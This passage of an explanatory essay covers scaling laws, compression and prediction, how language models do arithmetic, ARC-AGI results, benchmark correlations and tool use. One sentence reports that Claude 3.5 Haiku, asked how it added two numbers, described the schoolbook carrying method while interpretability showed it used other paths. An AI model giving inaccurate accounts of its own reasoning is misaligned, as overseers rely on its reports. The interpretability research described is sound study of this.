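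Nielsen also points out that nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator. He quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that in parts of particle physics, ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless until researchers build in the symmetries they already know. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that Sutton's lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. The contests between the two approaches mostly support Rezende. Learning made the biggest difference in scoring Go and chess positions, which experts do partly by intuition. Stockfish, however, kept its hand-written search, and ECMWF improved its learned rain forecasts by adding physical limits.

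### Scaling laws

For language models, the link between computing and performance is close enough to write down as a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. A/N^a is the penalty for limited parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited text. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly. E, A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from their results.

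They made mistakes in doing so. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's graphs and found that the published constants did not fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had made the predictions worse. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected formula is

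L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and training it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The penalty for its size is 482.01 divided by about 5,915, or 0.081, and the penalty for its text is 2,085.43 divided by about 27,737, or 0.075. Adding both penalties to 1.817 gives a loss of 1.974. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so each of the three middle rows below uses ten times as much computing as Chinchilla.

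| | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| Ten times the text | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.931 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.929 |
| About 3.2 times as much of each | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 |
| No limit on either | | | 1.817 |

Increasing both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens works best. The first tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.053, and the next would lower it by only 0.035. With the corrected constants, the best combination for Chinchilla's computing budget is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what the team chose. The constants printed in the original paper give 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens.

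Later work has mostly confirmed the advice while changing the details. An earlier law, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), had favoured much larger models trained on relatively little text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that other researchers attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team leaving some parameters out of its count. In that study, the advice held up under various changes to the inputs of the Chinchilla analysis. The original Chinchilla formula assumes that the model reads every token only once. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) describes an extension for text read more than once, in which extra passes count for less than new text.

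Another weakness is that the formula adds the two penalties, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) lets the penalties interact, as Kaplan's older law did. On one set of training runs, this cut the error in predicting the loss of larger models to about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, although the two formulas were almost equally good for the most distant predictions.

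Scaling laws are good evidence that computing matters, since anyone who knows N and D can predict a model's loss before it is trained. But the constants in a scaling law apply only to one training method and one kind of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same equation to models that fill in missing words throughout a text instead of always predicting the next one. For the same computing budget, these models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule calls for, and correspondingly fewer parameters. A scaling law can therefore predict the effect of more computing on a method that already works, but not the effect of switching to a better method.

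### The same computation without data or a method

The first argument against "only calculation" is that the same amount of arithmetic can give very different results depending on the data. Training a language model on tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes exactly as many operations as training it on the same amount of real text. But random text has no pattern to learn, so the loss on new random text can never fall below the natural logarithm of 32,000, or about 10.4, however large the model is. Something similar happened in practice with the image networks that learned completely random labels. They went through the same kind of training as a useful classifier but learned nothing that would help with a new picture.

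Computing power is just as useless without a training method. ALVINN, the small network that steered a vehicle, had 3,960 weights. If each weight could take only two values, there would be about 10^1,192 possible networks, so no computer could find a good one by trying them all. Gradient descent avoids this search by calculating, at each step, which way to change every weight. People worked out the mathematics that makes this possible, and no increase in computing speed could replace it.

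This is consistent with Sutton's view that researchers should build in methods that can discover things and leave out their own discoveries. But it rules out the stronger idea that anything will learn if it runs fast enough.

### One trained compressor

Pachocki, who traces most of modern AI's methods back to one trained predictor, gives the scaling argument a different emphasis. He writes that the process behind modern AI's abilities is much simpler and harder to interpret than that behind older software, though from afar modern AI may also seem to use a separate technique for each ability. He treats a predictor and a compressor as the same thing.

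The four words of the sentence "I really like chocolate" had probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.02. A method called arithmetic coding starts with the line from 0 to 1 and gives every possible first word a stretch as long as its probability, so "I" gets a stretch of length 0.10. It then divides that stretch among the possible second words in the same way, and "really" gets 5 per cent of it, or 0.005. After all four words, the stretch has a length of 0.00005. The sender only has to transmit a number inside it, and 15 binary digits are enough. A receiver with the same model divides up the line in the same way, finds which stretches contain the number and reads off the words. More probable words leave a longer stretch, which takes fewer digits to specify, so better prediction means better compression.

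Any compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it needs one bit fewer for one continuation of a text than for another, it is in effect treating the first as twice as likely. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, tried this with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program that has no learned parameters and saves space by pointing back to strings that occurred earlier in the text. Barry gave it Shakespeare's words to refer to and searched for the continuations that it compressed best. The output mixed characters' names and recognisable phrases with broken words such as "nocamest". How well a compressor predicts depends on the patterns it can use. Gzip can only reuse strings it has seen, so it cannot work out the answer to a new sum.

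*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves a more exact version of the equivalence. A next-token predictor can be turned into an order-preserving compressor, and the other way round, with almost no loss of accuracy. An order-preserving compressor keeps the codes in the same alphabetical order as the texts. Whether that condition is necessary depends on whether one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to undo. Most of cryptography assumes that they do, and multiplying two large primes is probably one. If a text consists of such products, each followed by its two factors, a compressor could store just the factors and recalculate the products. A program predicting the text from left to right would see each product first and have to factor it to predict what comes next. Pachocki's "equivalently" therefore needs a qualification,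 because some compressors are probably better than any practical predictor.

The main evidence that compression amounts to intelligence is still *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that found a correlation of around 0.95 between compression and test scores across about 30 models and 12 benchmarks. But those models came from before reasoning models, when pretraining accounted for most of the differences between models. Mowshowitz likes the measure but objects that it misses "at least half the picture" by leaving out post-training. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a serious gap in the case for scale, because developers can predict roughly how much a larger model's loss will fall but not what the model will be able to do.

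### How language models add

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained network to find out what it computes. Addition is a good case to study because people know exactly how a calculator does it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means the count returns to zero after 112, much as hours start again after 12. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. Thousands of training steps later, it began to get the others right.

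The researchers found that it was using trigonometry. The network had placed the numbers around several circles, so that each number corresponded to an angle on each circle. To add two numbers, it combined their sines and cosines with an identity from school mathematics,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

where w sets how far apart the numbers are on a circle. It then gave each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. Nobody had put sines or cosines into the training data.

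Larger language models seem to do something similar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and found that they represent numbers on a kind of spiral that repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 represents the last digit. For 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the correct answer, 95.

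Other studies describe the same ability as messier. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) found a collection of partial rules in models of similar size. One group of neurons might respond when the answer falls within a certain range and another when it is even, and each makes the answers that fit its pattern more likely. When enough of these rules overlap, the right answer usually becomes the most likely. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

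A language model would be a mere lookup table if it stored each sum with its answer. For whole numbers up to 99, such a table needs 10,000 entries and can't answer a sum that is missing from it. The network that added modulo 113 can't work like that, since it correctly answered thousands of sums it had never seen. It learned a real, though unusual, method of calculation. The partial rules are closer to lookup, and Anthropic's researchers even describe some parts of Claude as lookup tables, but a table of last digits needs only 100 entries and works for numbers of any size. A model built from such rules can handle new sums as long as the rules cover them, and it should become unreliable where they don't, for example with very long numbers. The two descriptions also overlap, because a neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 is both a partial rule and part of a pattern that repeats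 every 10.

These models also show that raw arithmetic has little to do with ability. A model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. The hardware does nearly all of them correctly, yet the model can still fail at a sum that a pocket calculator gets right with a tiny fraction of the operations.

### Was Deep Blue intelligent?

People were already arguing about whether calculation can amount to thought when machines could only calculate. After Deep Blue won in 1997, the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote in the *New York Times* that denying it thought about chess was like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. On this view, the amount of searching is irrelevant, since human thinking may also turn out to consist of many simple steps. McDermott still thought the machine had very little intelligence,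 because it could only play chess and couldn't even talk about the game it had just won.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. When Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the same newspaper that he had been wrong and that chess did not require thought. He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, just as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings.

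The philosopher John Searle thought that Deep Blue was not playing chess. In a 1999 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, he imagined a man who doesn't know the game, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass in symbols that stand for a position, and he looks up which symbols to pass out. He might play superbly without knowing that he is playing chess. Searle thought the symbols meant nothing to Deep Blue either, and that the real contest was between Kasparov and IBM's engineers.

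Searle's room argument doesn't help decide between calculation and learning, because if following rules for symbols can never amount to understanding, it makes no difference whether a programmer or a training process wrote the rules. His remark about the engineers fits Deep Blue, whose designers supplied about 8,000 features and most of the weights, but it hardly fits AlphaZero, whose designers gave it no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. McDermott and Hofstadter disagreed mainly about a word. Both observed that a machine can excel at one difficult task and have no ability at anything else. Excellence at a task is therefore poor evidence of general intelligence.

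### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet built a definition on that observation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can buy almost any level of skill, he argues, either by writing their own knowledge into a system or by giving it enormous amounts of training. A high score then reflects what went into the system more than how well it learns. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without the weights that he gives to different tasks, his formula amounts to

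intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the knowledge built into a system before it starts learning a task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond that experience. Deep Blue does badly on this measure because people supplied so much of its knowledge. AlphaZero had few priors but played about 44 million games of chess against itself, so it too was inefficient at gaining skill. Chollet defines these quantities using the shortest program that solves a task. Nobody can calculate that in practice, so he also designed a test.

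In that test, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling in every enclosed area, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, and solving it should require only basic notions such as objects and counting. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim. A player scores well by using few actions compared with people.

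Learned systems now score close to the maximum on all three tests. The scores below come from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The standard-setup scores come from the foundation's report on GPT-6 and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
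| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |

Earlier in 2026, the third test had seemed to show a basic limit. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two of the leading models of the time. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded games and found that the models often worked out what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Some dropped a correct idea or held on to a false one.

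OpenAI blamed part of its low scores on the test conditions. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize now publishes results for both conditions, but holds that a truly general system should manage with the standard one. Both positions are reasonable. People who play the games remember their earlier thinking, so a test that prevents the model from doing so is stricter than the one people took. But a gap of 30 points between setups means that the score depends on the setup as well as the trained network.

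The September result is harder to explain away. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when the model's reasoning was kept between moves, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. That median covers only people who completed the level, not those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, and acknowledges that they did not. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call the model generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

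A more basic doubt is how much the models relied on what they already knew. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the leading models' reasoning was still limited to areas that their training knowledge covered. The models in the table came later, and ARC Prize scored them on unpublished games, which is a fair test of whether the conclusion still holds. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken inside a game, while Chollet's formula also counts everything the system learned beforehand. For a language model, that includes much of the internet and possibly many practice puzzles. GPT-6 Astra learns these games in fewer actions than people do, but nobody knows whether it learns them faster by Chollet's full definition, because nobody has a good way to quantify its earlier training.

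The score also leaves out how much computing the model used. The run that reached 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is the price of a service for the whole test and the second covers only energy for a single game. Still, the model does a great deal of arithmetic to make use of the little experience it needs with a new game.

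The yearly ARC Prize competition limits that arithmetic by requiring entries to run offline on modest hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026, according to Faisal. Part of the gain came from better open models, whose training the limits don't cover. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on one of these models, with 176 billion parameters, that scored 87 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard and 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it tested guesses about the rules and saved what it found in files, without any training on the games themselves. The paper attributes the results to many small choices in design and training rather than to any single one. Size was not the only factor either, since a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, less than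 a two-thousandth as many, reached 36 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

Even a program with no neural network can solve some of these puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents one that searches for a short program to describe each puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written ideas about objects and patterns. It solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time on each. Combined with the neural network that had won the year before, it scored 32 per cent on the competition's leaderboard. The program is far behind the best learned ones, but it can write out every rule it finds in a form a person can read and check. Case and Danger don't want the field to go back to purely hand-written systems.

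## What makes a learned system general, and where does it stay narrow?

A system can learn and still be narrow, as Samuel's checkers program showed. A system's rules can be learned or written by people, and either sort can cover one kind of task or many, which gives four combinations.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | A pocket calculator | Almost empty; Cyc was the largest attempt |
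| Learned | AlphaFold | A large language model |

AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says it is odd that systems can beat biologists at protein folding without knowing what a protein or a cell is. AlphaZero is also narrow, though less obviously. Its training method worked for three games, but each network it produced could play only one.

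Whether the top right cell is really empty depends on what counts as a system. Any computer can run any program, and a satisfiability solver can help plan deliveries or check a circuit. But someone has to write each program or translate each problem into the solver's terms, so most of the generality comes from people.

### Expert systems and Cyc

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built *expert systems*, which applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Such programs could do well within their subject but could not detect when a case fell outside it. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat gave the example of a medical program that might diagnose a rusty car with measles.

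Lenat thought the programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he began to write it down. His project, Cyc, stored statements about everyday life in a logical language so that a program could draw conclusions from them. In 1986 he estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. By 2017 it had taken about 2,000 person-years, but it contained some 24 million rules and assertions, nearly a hundred times his minimum.

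Cyc's rules were meant to be a foundation for learning. Lenat (1995) wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and had very high hopes for the next ten years. But two decades later, the company behind Cyc was still adding knowledge by hand. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes staff interviewing experts and reading documents for each new customer. In one case, Cyc spotted possible insider dealing because it had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

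That rule is usually true, but it fails if one of the two people works nights or started yesterday. Lenat noted that even simple everyday statements were true only by default. Each exception needs another rule, which has exceptions of its own, so the work never ended. People also know many things they cannot put into words, such as how to recognise a friend's walk, so interviews cannot turn that knowledge into rules.

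### How one training task covers many

AlphaFold's training rewards only correct protein shapes. A language model also trains on a single task, predicting the next token, but that task contains many others. Its training text includes translations, recipes, proofs, program code and quizzes with answers, and the model lowers its loss by getting better at continuing any of them. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an article from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, notes that early large language models trained this way overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

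Generality also depends on *transfer*, where learning one task helps with another. A network that stores a medical fact in a form it can use in both English and French needs fewer parameters than one that stores it twice. Training text in one language can then improve its answers in the other. Transfer isn't guaranteed, though, since the Celsius converter forgot Fahrenheit when it learned Kelvin.

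In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 drew attention to another source of generality, learning from examples in the prompt. If a prompt reads "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", the model continues with "maison" without retraining. Adapting a model to a new task had usually meant further training on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got about 34 per cent of three-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt and about 80 per cent with a few dozen. So few examples could hardly have taught it addition, so they probably clarified the task.

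A prompt can also give a model a method. *Large Language Models* (2026) reports a very small test in which a model got only one of three multiplications right, answering 299 × 89 with 26,911, which is 300 too high. It got all three right when the prompt included a worked example of long multiplication.

### Is there one underlying ability?

If language models are general, a model that is good at one subject should tend to be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as for benchmarks in the same category.

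Researchers can also ask how much of the variation in scores a single number per model would account for. If all pairs of K tests have the same correlation r, the answer is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If 15 tests have a correlation of 0.73 with one another, a single common factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for 7 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70 per cent. Epoch AI found about half on newer benchmarks. For people taking intelligence tests, the share is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

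None of this proves there is one underlying ability. Schoolchildren's height and vocabulary also rise together, because both grow with age. Similarly, newer models have usually had more computing power and better training for every subject. Correlations can also come from overlap between tests. If there were 1,000 unrelated skills and each test drew on a random half of them, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500 skills and have a correlation of about 0.5.

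Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability drives all the scores, so improving it raises them all. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and do so because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI also found a weaker pattern that is slight evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic's Claude models did well at practical computer tasks but less well at vision and advanced mathematics, roughly in line with the company's priorities.

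Reasoning models may have weakened the common factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that this factor explained 92 per cent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent for models from late 2024 onwards. The second figure is based on only four models, so it is weak evidence at best.

Comparing models with people gives a stronger reason to doubt a single scale. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of task, so the single-number ECI is more useful for comparing models with each other than with people. Its four-part replacement is limited by sparse data, with scores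 for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in 1996, states that all learners do equally well on unseen cases if their results are averaged over every possible rule. Some people take this to mean that no learner can be general.

Suppose two switches control a lamp. The switches have four settings, and the lamp can be on or off in each, so there are 16 possible rules. A learner sees three settings and has to predict the fourth. For every rule that turns the lamp on in the fourth setting, another rule agrees on the first three and leaves it off. Any method of predicting is therefore right for eight rules and wrong for eight, whether it follows the patterns it finds or guesses the opposite.

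However, the theorem gives all rules equal weight, and almost all of them have no pattern. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings and 2^1,048,576 rules. Fewer than one in 2^48,576 of those rules could be written as a program shorter than a million bits. The rest are essentially long lists of arbitrary outcomes, unlike the wiring of a real house.

A general learner therefore needs to suit only the patterns that occur in the real world, where similar causes tend to have similar effects and the same parts turn up in many places. It will do badly where those patterns are missing, as in well-encrypted text. The theorem still shows that no learner can work without assumptions, and gradient descent's preference for fairly simple solutions is one such assumption.

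*Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly argues that hard mathematical problems need not keep AI weak, because proofs about all possible cases often reveal little about the ones people need to solve. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is intractable in the worst case, yet people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and to within 0.05 per cent of the best route for 1.9 million.

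### Uneven abilities

Even within school arithmetic, models' performance can be very uneven. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested three leading model families. With little reasoning, Gemini 3 was the best at bare exercises with numbers of ordinary length but solved only 26 per cent of a set of word problems. GPT-5.4 was the worst at the exercises but solved 97 per cent of the word problems. On questions about long lists of numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34 per cent.

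Some gaps close quickly once a computer can check the answers, as the ARC-AGI-3 gap did in 2026. Work that requires judgment is harder to train for, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One round of results cannot show whether this gap is shrinking.

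### Long arithmetic without tools

Language models can prove theorems and still make mistakes in long addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model that worked without tools became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors in addition and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models either misaligned the numbers, as if 1,234 were 12,340, or got a carry wrong in a borderline column, one that added up to 9 or 10. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of them. A model that gets each one right 98 per cent of the time gets all 15 right only 74 per cent of the time (0.98^15).

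When small language models get a multiplication wrong, their answers are often close to the right one. Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested several on 16,991 multiplications in *Close enough?* (2026). Qwen3.5-2B got 56 per cent right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1 per cent. When it got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 93 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent by chance. This would make sense if the model represented numbers partly by patterns that repeat every 2, as other researchers have found, but the Llama and Gemma models did not show the effect.

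Language models are getting better at multiplying long numbers. sanand0's *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, gave models seven multiplications of increasing length. *Are LLMs any good at mental math?* reports that in the first round, in May 2025, average success fell from 96 per cent on 12 × 12 to 10 per cent on two seven-digit numbers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got everything right in five attempts each, including a product of two nine-digit numbers.

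Writing out more steps helps on numbers longer than usual, but it takes much more computing. Ni found that extended reasoning raised Gemini 3's accuracy on these numbers from 63 to 85 per cent and used 21 times as many tokens. On numbers of ordinary length, it lowered accuracy from 93 to 86 per cent.

### How much text a child needs

By age 13, a child has heard roughly 100 million to 1 billion words, according to *Once Upon a Time* (2025). Llama 3, a language model from Meta, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). That is about 15,000 to 150,000 times as much text, if each token counts as a word. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because children also see and touch things and talk with adults, and no 13-year-old knows as much law or chemistry as Llama 3.

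Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, made a closer comparison, using parents' reports on 1,841 children and small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. In Frank's model of child learning, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

age^κ,

where κ measures how much learning speeds up. If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. The estimates for children were between 10.6 and 13.3, so the odds grew more than a thousandfold. For the language models, the equivalent figure stayed near 1. Older children may learn faster because their memory has matured or because the words they know help them work out new ones. The study doesn't establish the cause.

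There is no good evidence that the largest models are closing this gap with children. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, less than a tenth of Llama 3's total, while the amount of language children hear has stayed about the same. But developers use more text to get better models, so these totals do not show how much text a model needs to reach a fixed level. Results from small models are mixed. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on recordings of individual children's surroundings improved acceptably at grammar as the amount of text grew, but gained less in meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text.

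### Reliability over long tasks

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

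Small mistakes that add up over time cannot fully explain this. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) as those it completes half the time. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 per cent. (METR corrected a calculation error in March, so the exact figures may have changed.) A constant risk of failure would have put the 80 per cent figure above four and a half hours, so some fairly short tasks must have been hard for Claude for reasons other than their length.

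The tasks that models can finish 50 per cent of the time are quickly getting longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Progress at higher levels of reliability is less certain. METR expects a similar trend there, but a reader commenting on *METR time horizons now 10x/year* pointed out that the 80 per cent figures had begun to diverge from the 50 per cent ones. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic marking, and the models it tested did worse on messier work.

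### Letting a program do the sum

A language model can avoid many arithmetic errors by writing a program and having a computer run it. The first digits of 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 are easy to estimate, and the last must be 9 because 1 × 9 is 9. The middle digits are much harder. The ninth from the right depends on nine products, 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + … + 9 × 9 = 285, plus 26 carried from the columns to its right. The total is 311, so the digit is 1 and 31 carries to the next column. A model that answers at once has to write the left-hand digits before it has worked through any of these columns on the page.

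With access to the programming language Python, the model can instead write

```python
print(987654321 * 123456789)
```

The software around the model passes this line to Python, which multiplies the numbers by fixed rules and returns 121932631112635269. The software adds the result to the model's context, and the model copies it into its answer. The learned system interprets the user's request but doesn't do the multiplication itself.

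The choice of programming language still matters. In the informal test of May 2025, the answer key for this same product was wrong because JavaScript had rounded it, whereas Python keeps every digit of a whole number.

Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed far more accurate on long sums when it could run Python. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying the result. Ni recommends running code wherever reliability matters, but warns that the model can still misread a number or write the wrong formula, so someone should check the formula too.

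Running a program is also much more reliable than asking a model what the program would do. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 75 per cent of the time with extended reasoning, and 25 per cent without it, when predicting a program's output or its values partway through a run.

Connecting a language model to Python makes hand-coded calculation available for many more tasks, because people no longer have to write a new program for each one. Lenat came to favour a similar combination, proposing in a late paper to build a common-sense system like Cyc into large language models to make them more trustworthy, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*.

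## How is progress measured, and how much has there been since 2012?

Models' abilities are too uneven for any one number to capture how far AI has come, so researchers measure progress in three main ways. They score systems on a *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks), combine scores from many benchmarks into an index, or measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, called its time horizon. None of these records covers the whole period since 2012. The best record of the early years is for image recognition, time horizons go back to a language model from 2019, and the main index begins in 2023.

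### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues gathered from the internet. A yearly contest using ImageNet began in 2010. Programs trained on about 1.2 million of the photographs and then had to name the main object in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories that included more than 100 breeds of dog. Each program had five guesses per picture, and a picture counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

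| Year | Winner's error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

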